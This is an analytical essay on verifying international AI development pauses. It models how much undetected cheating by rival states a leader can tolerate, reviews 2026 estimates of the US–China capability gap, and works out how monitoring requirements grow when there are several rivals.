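# Tolerance of undetected cheating on AI limits when several states and firms compete

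## How a lead lets a state accept some undetected cheating by one rival

Some researchers propose arms control agreements for artificial intelligence because states that race each other may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Even when states monitor each other, such agreements always leave some room to cheat in secret. How much of that risk a state can accept depends partly on its lead. A state that is well ahead may have time to notice a rival's secret advance and respond before the rival catches up.

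Proposed AI limits differ in what they forbid. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, considers a fairly modest one, under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing on covered chips. An undeclared run above that amount is a breach. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, involves a stronger limit, a pause. The same two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the halt, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A as the test case for a mathematical model of how long such a pause can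 hold.

Verification means finding out whether the other side complies. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the U.S. Congress, breaks it into steps. The treaty text has to define compliance. Satellites, radars and inspectors collect data, analysts use the data to work out what the other side is doing, and political leaders judge whether it has breached the treaty. If they find a breach, they decide whether to complain, build up their own forces or leave the treaty. Doubt can enter at any of these steps, and Woolf states that no treaty is "100% verifiable".

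In the test-ban talks of early 1963, doubt about cheating arose because seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Checking would require site visits, which were also chances to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the War on the Rocks article points out that neither came from seismology.

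A cluster of thousands of AI chips draws a lot of power and is hard to disguise as something else, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. The logs that would show how it was used would also reveal how the laboratory operates. A state might also build a secret cluster or split one training run among several firms or countries. As algorithms improve, a run under the threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names algorithmic progress and distributed training as the developments that could make verification much harder.

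### Detecting a significant violation in time

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, Woolf reports, the United States judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. American officials chose this standard because nobody can detect all cheating. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty that no one can reach, and instead rated their confidence from very low to high.

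The Reagan administration considered "adequate" verification too weak a standard and called for "effective" verification, which was also meant to detect violations that did political but not military harm. The best-known wording came from Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator, who told senators considering the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on the New START treaty of 2010). Nitze was defining effective verification, but his sentence is close to what officials in the 1970s had called adequate, and Woolf observes that the two standards looked much alike in practice. According to Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, Secretary of State James Baker also wanted to detect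 "patterns of marginal violations" during the negotiations on START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, even where those violations posed no immediate risk.

This test depends mostly on what counts as "significant". According to *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association analysis, only large-scale cheating under START would have mattered militarily, because both sides kept large retaliatory forces. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, made the same argument to the Senate about New START, saying that extra Russian warheads would have little or no effect on American submarines at sea, so the United States could retaliate whatever Russia had hidden. The Senate committee judged the treaty effectively verifiable, though it conceded that it would remain difficult to know exactly how many deployed warheads Russia had. Ford describes the opposite case, in which all states have given up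 their nuclear weapons. One hidden bomb would then be significant at once, and the same monitoring would be far from adequate.

The United States could accept some doubt about warheads because its forces could survive an attack, but AI may offer no similar protection. The War on the Rocks article warns that nuclear agreements rested partly on mutual vulnerability, whereas a race that might end in a lasting monopoly offers no comparable reassurance. A leading state does have time to respond to cheating, provided its lead is real and it detects the cheating soon enough.

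### How a six-month lead becomes twelve months of warning

The lead is measured in calendar time. If the follower can do today what the leader could do six months ago, the lead is six months. In Gan's model, a leader that stops with a six-month lead loses its place after about twelve months rather than six.

The difference comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from one developer to another. A follower advances partly by its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows, and the further behind it is, the more there is to learn. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's monthly progress is

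a + δG

where G is the capability gap, a is the contribution of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays open and diffusion keeps flowing. Once the leader halts, the gap narrows, diffusion dwindles with it, and the last stretch depends mostly on the follower's own work. The gap reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG/a measured at the moment of the halt.

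The ratio of what the follower copies to what it discovers is u. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt is G/(a + δG) months behind, and T divided by that lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. With no diffusion this quotient is 1, so a six-month lead takes six months to close. When u is about 3.9 the quotient is 2, so the same lead takes twelve months to close.

Suppose the gap is 100 units. At u = 3.9, the follower initially closes it by 16.6 units a month, 13.2 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. After six months, 31 units remain and diffusion has slowed to about 4 units a month, so the follower needs another six months to catch up. At its initial speed, it would have caught up in the first six.

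However, Gan assumed the catch-up time of roughly twelve months in this calculation. Gan took that figure and the lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, and then solved for the share of the follower's initial progress that must come from diffusion for the two to be consistent. That share is about 80% for a six-month lead (81% in the fuller version, where research speeds up as AI improves), 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan acknowledges that no one has measured this share directly.

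A leader cannot tell from the size of its lead alone how long it could tolerate undetected cheating, because rivals that are all six months behind can take very different amounts of time to catch up. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress and its own research supplies the rest, catch-up time at the start of a pause drops from 12.0 months to 7.6. A follower that keeps pace through its own research alone needs 6.0 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion needs 4.4.

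### Why the time runs down while everyone complies

Under a pause, both countries stop advancing and the visible gap between them stays the same, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A covert programme (development that one party hides from the others in breach of the limit) that starts a year into the pause begins at the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but with twice the research capacity.

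Catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after 12 months of full compliance and 5.74 after 24. It falls by less than half each year because the follower's own research speeds up but diffusion does not. The simple formula gives similar results, with *T* falling from 12 months to about 8.2 when *a* doubles and to about 5.1 when it quadruples.

Catch-up time sets the response window, the time a complying state has to find a secret advance and act on it before it loses its position. Gan subtracts from catch-up time the months a government needs to restart its own programme after detecting a violation. The main example sets that delay to zero, so the window equals catch-up time. A fixed deadline for detection goes out of date if catch-up time shrinks. Suppose the parties agree at the outset that finding a violation within a year is soon enough. If a follower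 cheats in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

### Two ways to decide how much cheating is tolerable

A response window shows how long a state has to act, but how hard it must look for cheating depends on what it wants from monitoring. The Senate committee noted that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence, though the best verification persuades a rival not to cheat. Tolerance can therefore mean accepting any amount of hidden risk as long as the rival would not gain by cheating, or it can mean insisting that a rival who cheats anyway has only a small chance of going undetected.

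Gan works out deterrence with a small game. Each government first decides whether to join the agreement and pay its share of the monitoring, then chooses in private whether to pause or advance. Payoffs combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of survival (set at 1), the value of strategic control (set at 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one breaks out) and the costs of developing or waiting. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. That gives four outcomes for a country:

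- both comply: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it breaks out unanswered: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and both end with 1.0, although 2.5 was available.

Monitoring changes the gamble. Let m be the monitoring intensity, the expected number of true findings per month if a covert programme exists, and w the response window in months. The chance that no finding comes in time is then e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes gets 3.2. A cheater whom the other side catches in time sets off a race and gets 1.0. Compliance beats this gamble when e^(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2, the gain from cooperating over racing divided by the gain from breakout over racing. Taking logarithms gives

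m ≥ ξ/w, with ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, deterring a rival from cheating takes only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A rival that did cheat would have a 32% chance of being discovered in time and a 68% chance of succeeding. The agreement can still hold, because a 32% chance of the rival's payoff falling from 3.2 to 1.0 is just enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

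A government might not care to rest its security on that "if". It can choose a ceiling β on the chance that a breakout succeeds and require e^(−mw) to stay below it, which gives

m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

Keeping the chance of no finding within a 12-month window to 10% requires an average of 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. The average wait for a finding is then about five months, which leaves a margin of nearly seven months before the window closes. At the rate needed for deterrence, the average wait is far longer than the window, so there is no such margin.

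The two conditions require the leader to know different things. Deterrence depends on ξ, which depends on how much the rival wants a breakout, and the leader has to guess that. If the rival values a breakout at 5 instead of 3.2, deterring it takes 0.082 findings a month, and a leader that set its monitoring at 0.032 has unknowingly left cheating profitable. The ceiling depends only on the window and β, so the leader can calculate it without knowing the rival's payoffs. It is also closer to Nitze's standard, which was to detect the violation in time, whether or not the other side would find it tempting. But β is a political choice, much as three or seven inspections were, and a government that picks a low β has to meet a stricter requirement.

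### The shortest window an agreement can survive

In the model, each country joins only if the agreement, after the cost of monitoring, is still better for it than an open race. In the example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing and monitoring costs 27 for each unit of m, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Deterring a breakout requires at least 0.383/w, where w is the window in months. The two limits are equal at the critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

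The follower's catch-up time passes that value 18.9 months into the pause. The windows and deterrence figures in the table are Gan's, and the last column applies the 10% ceiling to the same windows.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month to hold success at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.27 |
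| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.40 |

Only the deterrence column is ever below the 0.056 that the countries would pay, and by month 24 it no longer is. Even on the first day, meeting the 10% ceiling costs more than they would pay. Meeting it at the example's price would take a window of about 41 months, or monitoring at less than a third of the cost. Even if both countries spent all they were willing to spend at the start, a cheater would still have about an even chance of escaping detection. On these numbers, a voluntary agreement can rest on deterrence but cannot offer the stronger assurance of the 10% ceiling. That seems a more uncomfortable result than the loss of deterrence by month 24.

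The last date at which the agreement is workable depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement workable through month 31.8 of a planned 36, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. If a government needs one month to restart after an alarm, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. Gan also considers a pause in which both sides verifiably do the same safety research. Cooperation then becomes safer and so more valuable, breakout becomes less tempting, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5, compared with the 60 months Plan A's pause is meant to last.

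This works only if a government that catches its rival cheating will actually restart. With the example's payoffs it will, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement then works only until month 10.4. Arms control raised the same worry in the 1970s and 1980s, when, Woolf recalls, many analysts opposed treaties with Moscow because they thought the United States would detect violations and then do nothing.

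### What the numbers rest on

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author working paper. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The main conditions are short enough to check by hand, and they hold up. But Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the payoffs and monitoring costs illustrative. The formula ξ/w can be right while 0.383 is wrong for any actual pair of governments, so the shape of the result (a shorter window needs proportionally more monitoring) deserves more trust than the 6.89 months or month 18.9. The model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that every finding is public, which no inspectorate has achieved. A government that first had to argue over whether the evidence was good would use up part of its window.

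The most serious caveat is that a leader who is overtaken may still finish first. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower passes it during the halt, but also shows that the leader can recover. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the entire 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but then it has no one to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader therefore restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. If arriving first decides the contest, the leader could ignore this cheater. The short windows apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state can use it before either side reaches the end. Which of these is true of AI is probably the largest open question about how much a leader can tolerate, and the model does not settle it.

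The follower must also accept possible cheating, without a lead to protect it. Gan assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and if 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the follower's position becomes the weaker one and the last workable date moves up to month 12.4. If two countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the other has no time to respond and no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. An agreement between equals can start only if a breakout would need to open a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive.

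Finally, the model has only two countries. The leader has one rival and one window to monitor, any cheating it finds must be that rival's, and a restart is an adequate response. The 0.032 figure does not account for a second follower.

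## How far apart the leading states and firms are

In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, a figure based on judgement. Tests that government institutes and researchers ran during 2026 produced similar estimates of the American lead over China, mostly between four and eight months. The top American firms are closer to one another than that, and the tests provide little information about any third country.

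Nearly all these figures compare released models. A laboratory's unreleased models may be months ahead of its released ones. Computing power, the stock of chips available for AI, is usually compared as a ratio rather than in months. A country can be far ahead in one of released models, unreleased models and computing power, and only slightly ahead in another.

### Released models in China and the United States

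The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It used the index to estimate how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lagged behind the best models overall from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the top model at the time was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test that requires the open model's central estimate to be higher. The strongest open models in those months were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so the result is also an estimate of China's lag.

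The same study puts the gap at 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. The same scores can therefore give a lag of four months, six months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, a model eight months older. It used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, in five fields, and committed to the list before seeing any results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

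In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack on a company network. The equivalent lag for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests.

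By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two groups used different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened since the summer.

Public benchmarks probably make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also suspects that open developers tune their models harder to public tests. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly.

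### Why headlines disagree with the tests

Rankings on a single skill have produced the most dramatic claims. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

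A test can also leave out the strongest competitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a November trial, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of planted software flaws, more per run than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The trial included no Anthropic models.

Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese scores at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. But in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. American firms had released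 new models in the meantime and Artificial Analysis had changed its benchmarks, but correcting for these changes would still not convert a percentage into months.

Estimates of the gap in months have been steadier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States at the end of the year, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half. Tom's Hardware reports the gap may reach nine months. Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and American labs have made distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder.

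### How close the American firms are

In the scores published with Epoch AI's May study, the lead alternated between Google and OpenAI. Google took first place on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI regained it on 11 December, Google took it back on 19 February and OpenAI on 5 March. The three completed leads lasted about three, ten and two weeks.

As of 28 May, Google and Anthropic were each about three months behind OpenAI on the stricter test, and Meta was nearly four months behind. Moonshot, the leading Chinese firm on the index, was about six months behind. The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between the American firms, so their order is doubtful. A state's lead, measured from its best laboratory, may shrink to weeks or a few months if that laboratory stops and a domestic rival does not.

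### Other countries

None of the 2026 evaluations by CAISI, AISI or Epoch AI gives a lag for a model from Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan or India. Older scores on Epoch's index are low. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French firm Mistral AI, scored 121 in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4 scored 126, and was trained with about a ninth of GPT-4's computation. Falcon-40B, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 104 in May 2023 with roughly a ninetieth of GPT-4's computation. These scores are too old to show where France or the Emirates stand now. Britain is hard to place because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but Epoch counts its models as American.

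CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Any open model from Mistral or a Korean laboratory was therefore probably at least six months behind the American frontier that month, although a closed model could have been nearer to it.

These countries can still use much better models than they build. Any government with enough chips can download and run the best Chinese model, which is four to eight months behind the best American one. Its ability to build the next model is further behind. Some governments may not want to build one. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) argues that smaller models fitted to local law, language and data can serve a state better than the largest ones. Its evidence is mostly a formal model that has not yet been calibrated, so it is a weak basis for assuming that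 such states will stay out of the race.

Some countries have advanced chips but no leading laboratory. Data centres in Asia outside China had been renting capacity to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware reports that the region had spare capacity after the new American rules.

### Internal models

Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too short, partly because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work. Withholding a model can change the visible gap without changing the real one.

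Suppose that American firms release each model as soon as it works, that Chinese firms are 6.5 months behind, and that the Americans then start holding every model back for six months. If Chinese progress continues at the same pace, Chinese models will soon trail the newest American release by only half a month, while still trailing the models inside American laboratories by 6.5 months. But Chinese firms also learn from American releases, and if the delay slows them by the full six months, they will stay 6.5 months behind the released models and fall 12.5 months behind the internal ones. Public rankings would show the American lead collapsing in the first case, although the internal lead had not changed, and holding steady in the second, although the internal lead had nearly doubled.

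ChinaTalk expects that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely.

A government can ask its own firms what they have not released, but it has to guess what its rival has not released. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese developers publish their best models, so for now the released models are a fair guide to those developers' capabilities. A covert programme would release nothing, so released models would not show how advanced it was.

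### Computing power

The largest gap is in chips. 80,000 Hours puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, although American models are only half a year ahead. CAISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5's performance, but Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about a seventh of the computation. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

Followers make up part of the difference by copying proven efficiency gains and training on the leader's outputs. An advantage in chips also translates into a smaller advantage in capability, because each step in capability takes several times more computation than the one before, so having 16 times the chips does not lead to 16 times the progress. The chips inside a country also differ from the chips its firms can use, because firms can rent data centres in other countries.

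### Which gap sets the response window

The catch-up formula from Gan's model uses the internal gap, which is the distance between the best models each side has, and the speed of the follower's own research. The gap between released models is only a proxy for the internal gap. The follower's research speed depends heavily on computing power.

We can put the measured figures into this formula. Gan assumes that 16 times the chips makes research four times as fast, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can reach a quarter of the leader's pace through its own work. If the follower has been keeping pace, diffusion supplies the other three quarters, and u, the ratio of diffusion to own work, is 3. Catch-up time is then 1.85 times the lead, so a lead of 6.5 months gives 12.0 months. This matches the figure Gan assumed, which is reassuring because the starting point is different, though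 the calculation still uses Gan's rule linking chips to research speed.

| Lead in internal models | Leader has 16 times the chips | Leader has 4 times the chips | Equal chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.4 months to catch up | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 6.5 months | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 8 months | 14.8 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

With 16 times the chips, each month of error in the estimated lead changes the window by nearly two months. The window is 3.7 months longer than the public figures imply if American firms are holding back models two months better than anything they have released, and 3.7 months shorter if China has a hidden model that is two months better. If the lead is four months, at the short end of the published estimates, the window is barely longer than the 6.89 months at which Gan's example agreement stops working. The calculation also treats all chips as research chips, although much of each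 country's stock serves customers.

Politicians and executives usually consider only the size of the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Given the figures above, that limit is too strict, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may influence a decision to cheat as much as any measured gap.

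The table compares American firms with OpenAI, and everyone else with the American frontier. It has no column for internal models because none of the works above quantifies the gap for those models.

| Competitor | Gap in released models | Gap in computing power | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, overall | 6–7 months | about 1/16 of the American total | late 2026 |
| China, cyber tasks | 6–7 months | – | October 2026 |
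| Z.ai (GLM-5.2) | 6 months overall, 4–7 on cyber tasks | – | June–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 8 months | about 1/7 of GPT-5's training computation | April–May 2026 |
| Google and Anthropic | about 3 months | – | May 2026 |
| Meta | nearly 4 months | – | May 2026 |
| France (Mixtral 8x22B) | more than 13 months | about 1/9 of GPT-4's training computation | April 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates (Falcon-40B) | 22 index points below GPT-4 | about 1/90 of GPT-4's training computation | May 2023 |
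| Britain, South Korea, Japan, India | no figure for their own models; 4–6 months if they run the best open ones | – | January–May 2026 |

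## How the calculation changes with several rivals instead of one

Gan's figure of 0.032 findings a month is for a leader with one follower. A real leader has several rivals at different distances behind it. Whether each extra rival calls for more monitoring depends on what the leader wants monitoring to achieve. If it only wants to make cheating a bad bet for each rival, it can consider them one at a time, and the rival hardest to deter determines how much monitoring it needs. If it wants a low chance that any rival cheats successfully, the risks add up, and it has to watch every rival more closely as their number grows.

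### Deterring each rival separately

The leader has a different response window against each rival, because some would catch up sooner than others. For rival *i*, the condition from the two-country game becomes

m_i ≥ ξ_i / w_i

where w_i is the window against that rival and ξ_i measures how much a breakout tempts it. Suppose there are three rivals, all with Gan's temptation of 0.383, and the windows against them are 12, 8 and 5 months.

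| Response window (months) | Findings a month to deter | Chance that a cheater succeeds at that rate | Chance that it succeeds at 0.077 findings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.032 | 68% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.048 | 68% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.077 | 68% | 68% |

A treaty that applies one standard to everyone needs 0.077 findings a month for each rival, the rate required to deter the rival with a five-month window. Adding a fourth rival with a ten-month window would not change that rate. In Gan's example, the countries will pay for no more than 0.056 per rival, so the five-month rival alone makes the agreement unworkable, although that spending would deter the other two. If inspectors can adjust their effort to each rival, the total for all three falls from 0.230 findings a month to 0.156, but the five-month rival still needs 0.077.

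The rival with the shortest window determines the required rate of findings only when all rivals find a breakout equally tempting. Deterring a rival with a 12-month window that values a breakout at 5 instead of 3.2 takes 0.082 findings a month, slightly more than deterring the rival with a five-month window. A leader has to guess how tempting each rival finds a breakout, so having more rivals gives it more chances to guess wrong.

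Considering rivals one at a time also assumes that each expects the others to comply. Gan points out that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even under an agreement with enough monitoring, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by advancing too. With the two-country payoffs, a 12-month window and monitoring a tenth above the minimum, complying beats cheating by 0.06 if the other side complies but does worse by 0.26 if the other side cheats. Complying is therefore the better choice only while the chance that the other side cheats is below about 18%.

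A country that would comply as long as the chance of cheating is below 18% would comply with one partner that has a 10% chance of cheating. With two such partners deciding independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 19%, so the country would do better to advance its own AI, assuming the payoffs stay at their two-country values. Monitoring at the 0.056 limit raises the 18% threshold to about 64%, so a group of several countries has a reason to pay for more than the minimum monitoring even if its only aim is deterrence.

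### Capping the chance that anyone succeeds

Now suppose a government wants to keep the chance of any successful breakout below β. If *n* rivals cheat and each escapes detection with probability q = e^(−mw), independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Holding this to β requires

m ≥ ln(1/q*) / w, with q* = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n).

For one rival, q* equals β and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For three rivals and β = 10%, q* is 3.45%, so each rival's chance of escaping has to be about a third of the 10% allowed for a single rival. With 12-month windows, that requires 0.28 findings a month for each rival instead of 0.19. The total for all three is 0.84 a month, about 4.4 times the rate for one.

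| Rivals that might all cheat | Findings a month for each | Total | Total compared with one rival | Chance that someone succeeds if each gets only 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 4.4 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.61 | 8.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 19.8 | 65% |

The monitoring required per rival rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so ten rivals need only twice as much monitoring each as a single rival does. Total monitoring rises somewhat faster than the number of rivals. Under deterrence, by contrast, the rate for each rival stays at 0.032, so three identical rivals need three times the total for one.

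The cap is calculated as if every rival cheated, however unlikely that is. A government that thought only one of the three would ever try could keep to 0.19. Deterrence affects how many try, but governments usually choose a cap to avoid relying on deterrence. If all three cheated while inspectors monitored them at 0.032, at least one would succeed 97% of the time.

How inspectors divide their effort matters because 0.28 findings a month is five times what Gan's countries would pay for. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study this problem for the International Atomic Energy Agency. They consider an inspector who must spread a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time over several independent parties, and look for the least effort that would deter all of them. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution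 of arms control verification resources*, treat the division of effort among states as a game with many players.

For a cap, dividing the tolerated risk unevenly among rivals saves little. If three rivals have windows of 12, 8 and 5 months, and β, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 10%, then giving each the same 3.45% chance of success takes 1.37 findings a month in total. The division that needs the fewest findings gives the five-month rival a 5% chance and the 12-month rival a 2% chance, and takes 1.35.

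### When cheating is correlated

These figures assume that each cheater escapes or fails independently. Rivals that hide their programmes in the same way, for instance in rented space in the same foreign data centres, may escape or fail together. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race among any number of teams, simplifies the calculation by assuming the extreme case, in which the teams that skip safety precautions are either all detected or all missed. With detection linked like that, 0.19 findings a month again holds the chance of any success to 10%, but any success now means that all three succeed. If detection were independent, the same monitoring would let all three through only one time in a thousand.

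A leader can set a safe standard without knowing how its rivals' chances of cheating undetected are linked. The chance that at least one succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so holding each of n rivals to β/n keeps the overall chance at or below β. For three rivals, 12-month windows and β = 0.1, this requires ln(30)/12 = 0.283 findings a month, only slightly more than the 0.281 required if the rivals' chances are independent.

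The more serious problem arises if cheating by one rival makes cheating by the others harder to detect. Analysts have to follow up each suspicious signal, and a fixed staff that can do this for one covert programme may be too small for three. Suppose the staff can produce 0.032 findings a month against a single cheater, which is just enough to deter it over a 12-month window. If three rivals cheat at once and the staff splits its time evenly among them, the rate against each falls to 0.011, and the chance of catching each one within the window falls from 32% to 12%. Cheating is then worth about 2.9 to each rival, compared with 2.5 when everyone complies. Each rival would therefore comply if the others complied, but cheat if they cheated.

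Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, describe the same pattern in crime and punishment. The same circumstances can support a high or a low rate of violations, and a higher probability of punishment can shift the rate from high to low if offenders are deterrable enough. This suggests that an AI agreement should have enough inspectors to handle every plausible cheater at once. In the example above, that requires a capacity of 0.096 findings a month, three times the capacity needed to deter one rival at a time, although most of it would go unused while everyone complied.

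Inspectors may also find cheating without being able to tell who did it, such as an undeclared training run in a country that rents its chips to several others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only imperfect evidence of who was responsible. The defender wants to punish the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes the wrong one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk of punishment and become more aggressive too.

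If three states are equally likely to own a hidden cluster and the evidence fits all of them, each attracts a third of the suspicion. If one of them becomes twice as likely to cheat, its share rises to a half and each of the others drops to a quarter. If the defender knows for certain which state owns it, suspicion is no longer divided and deterrence again involves only two parties.

Baliga and colleagues cite a cyberattack at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities say Russian military intelligence launched through North Korean internet addresses. They warn that a defender who concentrates on its main adversaries may encourage others to attack, which gives the main adversaries more cover. In their model, better detection can also weaken deterrence when the additional attacks it detects are hard to trace to an attacker.

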